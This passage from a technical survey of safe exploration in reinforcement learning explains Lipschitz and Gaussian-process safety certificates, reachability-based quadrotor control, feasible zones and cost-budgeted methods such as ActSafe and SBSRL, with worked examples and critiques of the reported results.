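L × λ + (σ/κ) × √(1 + ν) × √(2 ln((2 × number of cells/δ) × √(1 + ν))),

where σ is the noise level and δ is the permitted probability that any interval is ever wrong. The first term is there because a reading taken at distance λ can differ from the true value here by L × λ, and more readings do not remove this error. The rest allows for noise. Inside the logarithm, the program divides δ among all the cells and between the two functions, safety and reward, and √(1 + ν) is part of the price of checking the data after every step.

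With equal weights, κ and ν both equal the number of readings within λ. The table uses the settings from the grid test, which are L = 0.08, λ = 1, σ = 0.04, 400 cells and δ = 0.05.

| Readings within λ | Allowance for distance | Allowance for noise | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.253 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.102 | 0.182 |
| 25 | 0.08 | 0.039 | 0.119 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.020 | 0.100 |

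After one reading, the allowance for noise is more than six times the noise level, because the guarantee has to hold for every cell at every moment. After 100 readings, most of the half-width comes from the allowance for distance. Narrower intervals then require a smaller bandwidth, which makes each reading apply to fewer cells.

A cell with no readings within λ has an infinitely wide interval. The rover keeps the tightest bounds it has ever had for each cell, so a lower bound never falls and the certified region never shrinks. The lower bound for each starting cell begins at h.

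### Certified cells and possible cells

Suppose the threshold is 0.2, L is 0.1, and the interval for one certified cell runs from 0.5 to 0.7. Safety can fall by at most 0.1 per unit of distance, so at distance d it is at least 0.5 − 0.1d. This equals the threshold at d = 3, so the rover can count every cell up to distance 3 as safe. If neighbouring cells are one unit apart, that is 28 cells besides the measured one.

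The 28 cells join the region over several rounds because CoLSafe-MDP, like SafeMDP, adds only cells that the rover can reach in one move from the current region. If the region starts as the single measured cell, its four neighbours join in the first round and the last of the 28 join in the fourth. The return test excludes nothing here because safety depends only on the cell and the rover can move in all four directions, so it can always reverse its last move.

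The pessimistic safe set consists of the cells that pass these tests with the lower bound. To build the optimistic safe set, the rover runs the same tests with the upper bound. In the example, 0.7 − 0.1d is at least 0.2 up to d = 5. Judged from this one cell, the others fall into three groups:

| Distance | Lowest possible safety | Highest possible safety | What the rover does |
|---|---|---|---|
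| up to 3 | 0.2 or more | up to 1.0 | certifies the cell |
| more than 3, up to 5 | 0.0 or more | up to 1.2 | investigates |
| 6 | −0.1 | 1.3 | does not pursue it |

Cells outside the optimistic set are not necessarily unsafe with high probability, although Murali and colleagues describe them that way, as Wachi and Sui did before them. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast safety can rise as well as fall, so the cell at distance 6 in the last row could have a safety of 1.3, far above the threshold. The optimistic test checks only whether the best possible result at the measured cell would certify the distant one. If it would not, the rover can't determine from its current position whether the distant cell is safe.

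To show that a cell is unsafe, the rover would need an upper bound on safety at a nearby cell so low that safety could not rise to the threshold over the distance between them. For instance, if safety at one cell is at most 0.05, every cell less than 1.5 units away is unsafe, because safety there is below 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.2. Mistakenly describing the discarded cells as unsafe does not endanger the rover, which stays out of all uncertified cells regardless of the reason. But it would mislead anyone who used the discarded cells as a map of hazards.

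CoLSafe-MDP may discard very few cells. An unmeasured cell has an infinite upper bound, and once the optimistic set contains one such cell, every cell on the grid passes the optimistic threshold test. As the algorithm is written, the optimistic set can then expand by one step per round as long as it contains an unmeasured cell. A Gaussian process avoids this because its upper bound is finite even far from the data.

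### Where to measure and when to stop

In CoLSafe-MDP, an expander is a certified cell from which one move leads to a cell that is in the optimistic set but not yet certified. This definition is simpler than SafeOpt's. The rover takes the shortest certified route to the expander with the widest interval, collecting readings on the way. If there are no expanders, it drives to the certified cell with the widest interval.

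Exploration ends when every certified cell has a half-width at or below a limit the designer chooses. The limit must be greater than L × λ, because no amount of data can bring the half-width below that. The rover then assumes that each cell's reward equals its upper bound, plans the best route within the certified region, and corrects the bounds as it drives.

The time bound follows from counting. With the settings in the table and a limit of 0.1, a cell needs 97 readings nearby to meet the limit. Each trip to a cell adds at least one reading there, so the rover can choose the same cell at most 97 times. With 400 cells, it makes at most 400 × 97 = 38,800 trips. If the longest trip takes D moves, exploration ends within

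D × number of cells × readings needed per cell

moves. On an open 20 by 20 grid, D is 38, from corner to corner, and the bound is about 1.5 million moves. Murali and colleagues point out that this is the worst case, because each reading also informs the neighbouring cells.

Murali and colleagues also prove that the final policy's discounted reward is within 2 × limit/(1 − γ) of the best safe policy's. At γ = 0.99 and a limit of 0.1, this bound is 20, which is loose because no policy can collect more than 100 if each step earns at most 1. Without a smaller bandwidth, the limit has to exceed 0.08, so the bound stays above 16. The proof also requires the best safe policy to stay in cells that the rover has certified. Turchetta and colleagues proved that their region eventually covers everything within reach, up to ε, but Murali and colleagues give no such theorem.

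### Why the rover stays safe

The safety proof is short. With probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains the true value for every cell at every step. Suppose this is so. The starting cells are safe by assumption. Now suppose that every cell certified so far is safe, and that the rover certifies a new one from an old cell at distance d. Then

safety of the new cell ≥ safety of the old cell − L × d ≥ lower bound of the old cell − L × d ≥ h.

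The first inequality is the Lipschitz assumption, the second holds because the interval is correct, and the third is the certification test. The new cell is therefore safe, and by induction so is every cell the rover certifies. Because the rover only drives through certified cells, it never enters an unsafe one.

Here δ bounds the probability of failure over the whole run, so at δ = 0.05 the rover has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever entering an unsafe cell, however long it drives. This bound accounts for the chance that a confidence interval misses the true value, but the proof assumes that L is correct.

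### Tests on a grid and on Mars

Murali and colleagues compared CoLSafe-MDP with SNO-MDP, including its early stopping rule, on a 20 by 20 grid with random safety values and rewards. Neither algorithm entered an unsafe cell, and both found similar rewards. CoLSafe-MDP needed more iterations but certified cells faster in real time. Its running time hardly changed between 50 and 300 iterations, while SNO-MDP's rose steeply. To get SNO-MDP to work, Murali and colleagues had to change the settings Wachi and Sui reported, including fixing β at 4.1.

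The next experiment used a 40 by 40 grid of Martian terrain around a crater. A slope limit of 29 degrees made one-sixth of the cells unsafe.

| | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Reported number of certified cells | 1,979 | 674 |
| Unsafe cells entered while exploring | 0 | 1 |
| Time to explore | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Mean reward of the learned policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |

The first number cannot be right, because a 40 by 40 grid has only 1,600 cells, of which about 1,333 are safe. The paper's claim that CoLSafe-MDP certifies nearly three times as many safe cells as SNO-MDP depends on this number. If SNO-MDP's 674 is correct, certifying every safe cell would give only about twice as many. The running times are better evidence for the method because they do not depend on the count.

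### Investigating only what the task needs

Apart from SNO-MDP with early stopping, the algorithms so far try to certify every state within reach, even though a rover whose samples all lie to the east has little reason to map the west. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduces GoOSE, which uses the task to guide which states it tries to certify. GoOSE can be added to any learning algorithm that ignores safety. That algorithm suggests a state to visit from the optimistic set. If GoOSE has already certified the state, the agent goes there. Otherwise, GoOSE gathers evidence about whether the state is safe.

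To find that evidence, GoOSE ranks the uncertified states in the optimistic set by how useful they are for reaching the suggestion, for example by their distance from it. It picks the highest-ranked states that measurements at certified states could help certify, then measures the most uncertain of the certified states that could help. It repeats this until it certifies the suggestion or drops it from the optimistic set. If it drops the suggestion, it gets another. It also stops measuring a state once it has estimated the safety there to within ε. The aim is much like that of the agent that needs to be right only about its critical set, except that GoOSE investigates without trying anything unsafe.

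GoOSE also expands the safe set faster from the same data. In a row of cells where each cell's lower bound is enough to certify the next, SafeMDP certifies one more cell per round, while GoOSE repeats the tests until nothing changes and certifies the whole row in one round.

Turchetta and colleagues describe a dropped suggestion in two ways. In one place they call the excluded states unsafe with high probability, which has the same flaw as before. Elsewhere they write that the suggestion "cannot be guaranteed to be safe" at the chosen accuracy, which is what the test shows.

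### When moves can go wrong

In all of these algorithms, each move has one known result. A rover on sand may skid into the next cell, and the certificate for its intended cell is then no help. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, extended GoOSE to random moves. Their agent still knows the probability of each result, so only the safety values are unknown. (Learning the dynamics as well is a separate problem.)

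Both the return test and the arrival test become stricter. A state is returnable only if it has an action with some chance of progress towards the safe region and no chance of leaving the states that pass the threshold test. A skid may land the agent in a state without such an action, so the algorithm removes those states and repeats the test on the rest until every remaining state passes. From any of these states, the agent can keep trying without leaving the set, and because every try has some chance of progress, it eventually gets back to the safe region with probability 1. The arrival test then requires every possible result of a move, not just the intended one, to be returnable.

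Shinde and colleagues tested this on a simulated ground robot that reached its intended cell only 35 per cent of the time and otherwise skidded to one of two diagonal cells. They compared their method with a version of GoOSE that checked its next intended cell before each move. In 80 trials across eight maps, their method reached the goal every time without violating the safety limit. GoOSE reached the goal in 35 per cent of trials and violated the limit in the rest. The skidding was deliberately extreme, so we can infer little about ordinary terrain from the size of the gap, but the trials show that certifying only the intended cell can fail badly.

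The version for continuous positions drops the return test because tracking the sets takes too much computation, so the robot can get stuck. Over 425 runs, it reached the goal 70 per cent of the time and had violations in 7 per cent of runs. GoOSE reached the goal 42 per cent of the time and had violations in 50 per cent. The method also controlled a real robot arm pushing its way between Pringles cans of unknown weight without tipping them too far. The arm got through two arrangements of cans safely, while an arm that headed straight for its goal knocked cans over.

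### Where the smoothness constants come from

The main objection to this approach is that someone has to supply the smoothness constants. A Gaussian process guarantee requires an upper bound on the function's norm, which measures how large and irregular the function is relative to the chosen kernel. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing this norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a numerical bound. They also report that every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of used a rule of thumb instead, typically a fixed width of two to four standard deviations, so the guarantee no longer holds.

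They measured this drawback by generating 100 functions with a true norm of 10 and running each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on each function.

| Version | Runs with a violation | Worst function | Runs that never got started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed width of 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% |
| Norm limit 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% |
| Norm limit 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% |
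| Norm limit 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% |

With the norm limit set too low, the algorithm failed on the worst function more than 13 times as often as the 1 per cent the designer had allowed. The average failure rate across functions was only 0.86 per cent, but the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function. The designer of a real system has only one function and doesn't know whether the algorithm will fail that often on it. Setting the norm limit far too high is safe but often prevents any exploration, and even the correct limit stopped almost a third of the runs from starting.

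Their own reply to the problem is to take the Gaussian process out of the safety test. In their algorithm, LoSBO, the designer supplies L and a limit E on the size of the noise, and the agent certifies a setting if

reading − E − L × distance ≥ h.

With a reading of 0.55, E = 0.05, L = 0.1 and h = 0.2, this again certifies everything up to distance 3. If both constants are right, the certificates are always correct, not just with high probability. The Gaussian process is still used to choose where to measure, but its errors can no longer affect safety, so the designer can tune it freely. In the same test, LoSBO had no violations, almost always got started, and ended with better scores on average than any version in the table. It does not guarantee exploring everything within reach, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it gets stuck on some unusual functions. CoLSafe-MDP is a similar partial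 solution. It allows unbounded noise and needs no limit on the norm, but it still needs L.

One argument for relying on L is that engineers can understand it. It is the steepest slope the safety function can have, and *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) suggests deriving it from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. Shinde and colleagues add that L need not be accurate, because a cautiously high value keeps the agent safe, though it reduces performance. A value that is too low is dangerous, as the spaceship example showed.

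Researchers disagree about whether the agent could learn L from its own data. Murali and colleagues see an advantage in L because it can be more intuitive to estimate from data than the norm. Fiedler and colleagues reject such estimates when no violation is acceptable, because the agent would have to collect the data before it knew which measurements were safe. Fiedler and colleagues have the stronger argument, because the steepest change seen so far only shows that L is at least that large, and there may be steeper changes in places the agent has not reached.

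Murali and colleagues tested CoLSafe-MDP on Mars terrain with the same L of 0.08 that they used on the random grid. Because they measured safety by the tangent of the slope, using this value means assuming that the ground takes almost seven units of distance to steepen from level to 29 degrees, which is a strong assumption near a crater. In the tests of LoSBO, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function and added 10 per cent. LoSBO's record of no violations therefore comes entirely from runs in which L was correct, and does not show whether the method stays safe when L is wrong.

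## Learning the dynamics and the safe region together

SafeMDP, GoOSE and CoLSafe-MDP start from known dynamics and learn which places are dangerous. A quadrotor usually poses the opposite problem, because its designer knows that hitting the floor is a failure but not exactly how the vehicle will respond to its controls. The agent needs a model of the dynamics to work out which state-action pairs are viable, but it can safely collect data for that model only from pairs it already considers viable.

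### Playing against the worst disturbance

*Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, 2014) splits the dynamics into a part the designer supplies, such as gravity and the effect of thrust, and a disturbance, which covers everything else, such as air drag. After each step, the program estimates the disturbance in that state by subtracting the predicted acceleration from the measured one. A Gaussian process turns these estimates into an interval for the disturbance in every state.

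The program then treats flying as a game against an opponent who can choose any disturbance within the interval and tries to cause a crash. For each state, the safety function V gives the clearance from floor and ceiling that the controller can guarantee against this opponent. The states where V is at least 0 form the safe set, which is the viability kernel under the worst disturbance the model allows. Engineers call this calculation Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, after the equation it solves.

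Suppose full thrust would slow a falling quadrotor at 5 m/s² without disturbance, and the model allows a disturbance of up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction. In the worst case the vehicle slows at only 3.5 m/s², so from 2 m/s it needs 2²/(2 × 3.5) = 0.57 metres to stop. At that height a safety controller has to take over from the learning algorithm, which can apply any control while V is above 0. If new data narrow the disturbance range to ±0.5 m/s², the vehicle needs only 0.44 metres to stop, and the learning algorithm can fly lower.

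Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, tried this on a quadrotor whose learning algorithm began with all its control weights at zero, so the vehicle fell when it started in mid-air. The safety controller, using a fixed interval of ±1.5 m/s², applied full thrust and stopped the fall just above the floor. The vehicle never crashed, and the algorithm could climb after about 40 seconds and roughly follow a path between heights of 1.5 and 0.1 metres after 60.

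The interventions slowed learning because the algorithm learns from the effects of its own commands, and it got no useful data while the safety controller was overriding them. In a simulation of a cart swinging up a pole, Akametalu and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a penalty that rises near the edge of the safe set. The algorithm then learned the task faster and needed fewer interventions.

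### When the model is wrong

If the interval is too narrow, the safety controller acts too late. Suppose the program allows for a disturbance of only 0.15 m/s², but the true disturbance is 1.5 m/s² downwards. The safety controller doesn't act until the falling quadrotor is 0.41 metres above the floor. The quadrotor needs 0.57 metres to stop, so it hits the floor at about 1.1 m/s.

Akametalu and colleagues created such a case on a real quadrotor by using an interval ten times narrower than the cautious one from an earlier flight. The vehicle hit the ground twice in 60 seconds. They then repeated the flight with a check that compares each new reading with the interval. When a reading is near the edge of the interval or outside it, the program shrinks the safe set to the states where V is at least its current value. The vehicle did not crash in this flight. The readings repeatedly did not fit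 the model, so it retreated to the state that the program rated safest and stayed there until it had a new model.

Retreating helps because the interval does not have to be correct everywhere. For any c ≥ 0, the safety controller can keep the vehicle among the states with V ≥ c if the interval is correct along the edge of that region. A vehicle at a high value of V has many such edges between it and the ground, and the interval has to be correct along only one of them.

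Fisac and colleagues based the check on a probability instead. Suppose the disturbance in one state is estimated at 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the 95 per cent interval is ±0.98. New readings then move the estimate to 0.8. If the standard deviation stays the same, as it did in their flights, the chance that the true disturbance lies inside the old interval falls to 64 per cent. If the designer has set a threshold of 80 per cent, the safety controller takes over.

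In their second test, the researchers replaced the cautious starting interval with one estimated from the quadrotor's own flight data. The program took about 2 seconds to compute a new safe set from the first 10 seconds of flight, and this set was too large. The vehicle soon met disturbances near the edge of the new interval, and the safety controller intervened several times. A third safe set, based on 20 seconds of data, lay between the first two, and the check triggered no further interventions. In the last test, the researchers switched on a fan whose effect grew stronger near the floor. The vehicle hit the ground repeatedly when it flew without the check, but with the check it avoided the windy region for the rest of the flight.

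These flights had no formal guarantee of safety from start to finish, because the interval has a 95 per cent chance of being right in each state separately, not in all of them at once. To guarantee safety for the whole flight, the program would have to estimate the probability that the interval is right along an entire edge, and the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at a time. The program therefore checked only the current state, which limits the chance that the safe action lowers V at that moment.

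The check can also raise false alarms. In the simulations in *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021), measurement noise alone sometimes made the safe set contract. The paper's main contribution is a method for updating the previous safe set instead of recomputing it from scratch.

### Requiring a return to the goal

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, require the system to avoid failure and also settle at a goal state, such as a pendulum standing upright. They use a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that is 0 at the goal and positive everywhere else. If the function decreases at each step from every state where its value is at most c, other than the goal, then a system that starts in this set of states stays there and eventually reaches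 the goal. Such a set is called a region of attraction.

Suppose the Lyapunov function is x². If the model predicts that the system will move from 1 to between 0.7 and 0.9, the function falls from 1 to at most 0.81, so the step passes. If the model predicts a move from 2 to between 1.6 and 2.2, the function could rise from 4 to 4.84, so the step fails. The agent starts with a policy known to work in a small region. It measures the most uncertain state-action pairs among those whose worst-case next state is still inside the region, then uses the better model to improve the policy and enlarge the region.

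Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with high probability, an idealised version never leaves the region of attraction and eventually explores as much as an agent that knew, to within ε, the effect of each step inside the region. A practical version trained a neural network to balance a simulated pendulum. It enlarged the region with 50 data points and never let the pendulum fall. It lacks the exploration guarantee, and its intervals extend two standard deviations on either side of the estimate, which again cover each state separately. Requiring a return to the goal also excludes some viable states. If the goal of the five-state spaceship is state 1, then state 3 is outside every region of attraction, because the ship can hover there but never climb back.

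### Sets of possible next states

None of this work establishes how far an agent can expand its safe region when it must also learn the dynamics. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) addresses this question with a method called Safe Equilibrium Exploration (SEE). SEE uses an uncertain model instead of probabilities. The model maps each state-action pair to a set of possible next states, and it is well-calibrated if every pair's set contains the true next state.

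A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs in which no pair starts from a failed state and every next state that the model allows has at least one action in the zone. An agent that stays in the zone can therefore always continue, whichever possible next state occurs. The largest feasible zone is the union of all feasible zones. If the model is exact, this is the viable set.

To find the largest zone, SEE gives each pair a danger value γ^N, where N is the number of steps until failure if the worst possible outcomes occur and the agent responds as well as it can. With γ = 0.9, a pair that could lead to failure in three steps has the value 0.73, and a pair from which the agent can always avoid failure has the value 0. The values satisfy

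danger(x, u) = γ × max over possible x′ of [ min over u′ of danger(x′, u′) ],

except that the value is 1 wherever x is already a failure. The pairs with value 0 form the largest zone.

The barrier equation of Castellano and colleagues has several solutions, including one that labels every state-action pair unsafe. The equation here has only one solution, because of the factor γ. For example, full thrust in state 3 of the spaceship leads back to state 3. With γ = 0.9, the value of that pair can be at most 0.9 times itself, so it must be 0.

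### Why the agent needs continuity

Suppose the agent has found the largest zone under its current model. Any other pair that starts from an acceptable state could, under that model, lead to a state with no action in the zone, or the pair would already belong to it. The agent collects data only inside the zone, and measuring those pairs more precisely does not rule out that outcome. Yang and colleagues prove that the zone can grow only if a new model excludes an outcome that the old model allowed for some pair outside the zone.

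The data must therefore rule out outcomes at pairs the agent has never tried. This would be impossible if the dynamics could change arbitrarily from one pair to the next, because the data would always be consistent with a world in which every pair outside the zone crashes the agent. Yang and colleagues assume that the dynamics are Lipschitz with constant L, so two pairs at distance d lead to states at most L × d apart.

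Let L be 1, and suppose the agent observes that an action leads from state 1 to state 1.2. From 1.5, which is 0.5 away, the same action must lead to a state between 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 and 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7. If the agent previously knew only that the action would lead from 1.5 to a state between 0 and 3, and the state must not exceed 2, it had to reject the action there. It may now be able to allow the action.

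The next state must stay below 2, and every state from 0.7 to 1.7 must also have an action in the zone. Repeating this action does not meet the second condition, because in the worst case it raises the state by 0.2 each time, from 1.5 to 1.7, then 1.9, then 2.1. The agent can admit the action at 1.5 if it knows that another action, such as braking, is safe in all states up to 1.7.

If the first observation had been a move from 1 to 0.8, the agent could have admitted much more. The action would then lead at worst to x − 0.2 from any state x between 1 and 2. If the earlier range was 0 to 3 everywhere, the agent could use this single observation to certify the action in every state from 0 to 2.

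With stronger assumptions, a designer can use data to predict what happens farther from the observed states. For a linear system with n state variables, *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (2023) gives an algorithm that either learns the dynamics from at most n observations, each safe for one step, or proves that safe learning is impossible. If the designer knows that the next state is a constant multiple of the present one, a move from 1 to 1.2 shows that the constant is 1.2, so the system moves from 1.5 to 1.8. A designer who assumed a Lipschitz constant of L = 1 would have predicted a range of 0.7 to 1.7 and wrongly excluded 1.8, because this system's Lipschitz constant is 1.2.

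### Alternating between the zone and the model

SEE repeats two steps until neither changes anything.

1. Find the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. Try every pair in the zone and replace its set of possible outcomes with the one observed. Then delete every outcome outside the zone that is incompatible with the Lipschitz constant. The result is the least uncertain model for that zone.

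The sets of possible outcomes never grow, because the second step only deletes outcomes. The zone never shrinks, because a zone that is safe for every outcome in a set is also safe for any smaller set of those outcomes. With finitely many states and actions, the process must therefore stop after finitely many rounds. At this stopping point, which Yang and colleagues call an equilibrium, the zone is the largest safe one under the model, and data from the zone cannot reduce the model's uncertainty any further.

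The quadrotor's safe set could grow too far and then shrink, but SEE's zone only grows, because SEE takes it as certain that the starting model contains the true dynamics and that L is large enough. Yang and colleagues point out that a model that excludes the true outcome may still keep the agent safe, as long as its worst outcome is at least as dangerous as the true one. But nobody can check this without knowing the true dynamics, and SEE has nothing like the quadrotor's in-flight check.

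They also assume exact observations and an agent that can start a run in any state. SEE needs no return test because of the second assumption, but a real spaceship that flew to state 3 could never try the remaining pairs in states 1 and 2.

### Which outcomes can the agent delete?

A complete description of the dynamics gives every pair one of its possible outcomes. An outcome should stay in the model if at least one complete description contains it and respects the Lipschitz constant. To find such descriptions, Yang and colleagues draw a graph with a point for each possible outcome of each pair. They join two points if the points belong to different pairs and their outcomes are close enough to satisfy the Lipschitz constant. Each description that respects the constant is then a clique, a group of points that are all joined to one another, with one point for every pair.

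Deciding whether a graph contains a clique of a given size is NP-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for it. SEE therefore uses a simpler test. It deletes an outcome if some other pair has no outcome compatible with it, and repeats the test until nothing is left to delete.

The simpler test can leave impossible outcomes in the model because it compares only two pairs at a time. Take three pairs, each one unit from the other two, with L = 1, so their outcomes must all be within 1 of each other. The first pair may lead to 0, 2 or 4, the second to 1 or 4, and the third to 0 or 3. If the first leads to 2, the second must lead to 1 and the third to 3, but 1 and 3 are too far apart, so 2 is impossible. The test still keeps 2. An extra outcome cannot endanger the agent, since it only makes the model more cautious, but it can make the zone smaller.

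With N pairs and at most M possible outcomes for each, the running time grows as N³M³ in the worst case. Yang and colleagues suggested neural networks for larger problems but did not test them.

### Tests on three control tasks

The first test was a double integrator, in which the action changes the velocity and the velocity changes the position. Position and velocity both had to stay within fixed limits, which gives 6,355 state-action pairs on a grid of whole numbers. The starting model was exact for 39 pairs near the origin. For the rest, it allowed every grid point within 2 units of the true next state, up to 13 points. The second test was a pendulum with limits on its angle and speed. The third was a unicycle that moved at constant speed and had to steer around a rectangular obstacle.

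| Task and setting | Rounds | Share of the true largest zone found |
|---|---|---|
| Double integrator, L = 1.73 (the true value) | 8 | 100% |
| Double integrator, L = 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| Double integrator, L = 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| Double integrator, only one pair known exactly | 1 | 0.04% |
| Pendulum, standard settings | 14 | 52.05% |
| Pendulum, L = 4 instead of 3 | 1 | 8.55% |
| Pendulum, more uncertain starting model | 6 | 10.10% |
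| Unicycle | 10 | 95.78% |

The agent never violated a constraint, which was expected because the researchers built the starting models around the true dynamics and never set L below its true value for the double integrator. They suggest that in practice a designer could build the starting model from plausible ranges for quantities such as mass and friction, or from confidence intervals fitted to earlier data.

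Overestimating the constant L is safe, but an overestimate of 16 per cent cut the share of the double integrator's zone from 100 per cent to about 1 per cent. The coarse grid is probably part of the reason. One unit away from a measured pair, constants of 1.73 and 1.90 both allow nine grid points as outcomes. A constant of 2.00 allows 13, as many as the starting model did, so the agent learns much less about neighbouring pairs from each observation.

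Yang and colleagues advise starting with an overestimate of L and lowering it until the zone is large enough, without going below the true value, but the agent cannot tell when the estimate has fallen too far. They also describe a statistical method that estimates L from the steepest changes in earlier data. Fiedler and colleagues' objection that the data may not include the steepest places applies to this method.

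A single constant for the whole system must also be large enough for the place where the dynamics change fastest, which makes the method too conservative everywhere else. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) has this drawback, but it computes safe sets from recorded motion with only a Lipschitz constant and no model of the dynamics. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction*, replaced the constant with a Gaussian process, which makes the method most conservative where data are scarce.

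In a test with 100 exact observations, Oh and colleagues' method found 63 per cent of the true safe states with a guarantee of at least 90 per cent. A variant whose guarantee covers only the grid points used in the calculation found 75 per cent. Both found more than the earlier method, even though that method used a constant computed from the true dynamics. They drew the test system from the Gaussian process that their method assumes, so here too the main assumption was true by construction.

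### Why the zone can stop short

The pendulum's zone stopped growing at about half its true size. Yang and colleagues give two possible reasons, which the experiment does not distinguish. The data from inside the zone may not have been enough to certify the rest, even with a perfect calculation, or the simpler deletion test may have kept impossible outcomes that blocked the expansion.

The first reason applies even with unlimited computing time, because a system can have more than one equilibrium. The true largest zone is always an equilibrium, since an agent with data from every pair in it would certify exactly those pairs. But SEE builds outwards from what the starting model can certify, so it stops at the smallest equilibrium. The agent may then stay in a small zone because it lacks data that it could have collected safely in a larger one.

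Disconnected safe regions are the clearest case. Suppose the state must lie between 0 and 2 or between 5 and 7, with L = 1, and the agent has measured every pair in the first region. The nearest measured state is 3 units from the second region, so the data leave a range of outcomes 6 units wide there. That range cannot fit inside a region 2 units wide, and observations from farther away are even less precise. The agent therefore cannot certify any pair in the second region unless its starting model is accurate there. Yang and colleagues expect exploration to fill at most the connected region that contains its starting zone, and to need a new starting zone in any other region.

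## Methods for large state spaces: safety filters, sampled models and backup policies

SEE needs a list of every state-action pair before it can find a feasible zone, and Hamilton–Jacobi methods usually compute a value for every cell of a grid. Wang and Zhang used such a grid as a reference for a simple car that steers around an obstacle at constant speed. They divided each of its two position coordinates into 91 steps and its heading into 40, for a total of 331,240 cells. Walker, a simulated walking robot that researchers often use as a test, has 17 state variables. With only ten steps per variable, its grid would have 10¹⁷ cells, and a computer checking a billion cells a second would need about three years for a single pass.

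Finding the exact worst case is impractical too, even for a single policy. Infinitely many dynamics functions fit the agent's data, and the agent would have to find the one under which the policy does the most harm.

For large systems, researchers have the agent simulate a policy in a learned model and judge the safety of only the states and actions that the simulation reaches, instead of computing the whole safe set.

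### Policies with a cost budget

Much of this work also changes what "safe" means. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, and a policy is safe if its expected total cost over a run is at most a budget d. If a crash costs 1 and the budget is 0.1, a policy that crashes in one run out of ten is safe. The next three methods use this definition. Each needs some unused budget to move beyond its starting policies, so none could do so with a budget of zero.

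As, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), in *ActSafe*, applied the confidence-bound expansion of SafeOpt to whole policies. The designer supplies some policies that are known to be within budget, the reward and cost functions, Lipschitz constants, and a Gaussian process model of the dynamics with a limit on the norm. A new policy joins the safe set if

worst-case cost of a certified policy + distance to the new policy ≤ d.

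The distance is a very cautious upper limit on how much the expected cost can change when the actions change. For example, runs might last 100 steps, with a cost of at most 1 per step, noise with standard deviation 0.1, and Lipschitz constants of 1. If the new policy's actions then differ from the old one's by 0.001 everywhere, the formula gives a distance of about 100, the most any run can cost. With a spare budget of 1, the actions may differ by only about 0.00001.

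ActSafe first runs the certified policies that pass through the most uncertain parts of the model. This lowers the worst-case costs, so more policies can be certified. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to maximising reward. Yarden As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode stays within budget and the final policy is nearly the best of those that can be reached by expanding the certified set in this way. The number of exploratory episodes in the theorem grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number by at least 64.

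They acknowledge that this algorithm is difficult to implement for continuous states and actions. Their program drops the distance rule, accepts any policy whose worst-case cost is within budget, and estimates that worst case with a heuristic. With Gaussian processes, it incurred no cost in ten episodes on a pendulum and on a cart with a pole. A version that planned with the average model did incur costs but ended with a higher reward.

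For tasks where the agent sees only camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with a set of neural networks. A network with random starting weights can't predict which states are unsafe, so the agent first collected 200,000 steps of data without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. On three navigation tasks, ActSafe then had much lower safety costs than LAMBDA, an earlier model-based method, and slightly lower rewards. LAMBDA and the other baselines had the same warm-up, so the comparison is fair. But by the time of these results, the agent had already been free to behave unsafely, in a setting where that did no damage.

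### Sampling the dynamics

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the search for the worst case with a finite sample. Their method, SBSRL, draws M complete dynamics functions from the Gaussian process and simulates each candidate policy under each one. A policy passes only if its expected cost is within a slightly reduced budget under every sampled function.

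Suppose a plan would crash the car in 5 per cent of the plausible dynamics, say those in which the tyres grip badly. One sample misses this danger with probability 0.95, so M independent samples all miss it with probability 0.95^M.

| Share of plausible dynamics in which the plan fails | Chance that 5 samples miss it | Chance that 30 samples miss it | Samples needed for a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
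| 20% | 33% | 0.1% | 14 |
| 5% | 77% | 21% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 74% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 97% | 2,995 |

These figures are for one plan, chosen before the samples are drawn. A planner searches for rewarding plans that pass, so it tends to find the ones that pass by luck. If it considers 20 rewarding plans that each fail in a different 5 per cent of the dynamics, and their chances of passing all 30 samples are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 99 per cent.

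The theorem avoids this problem by asking for more. At least one sample has to be within a distance ζ of the true dynamics for every state and action. That sample then protects against every dangerous plan at once. The number of samples that guarantees this with probability 1 − δ is

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − q), with q = e^(−n(B²/2 + φ)).

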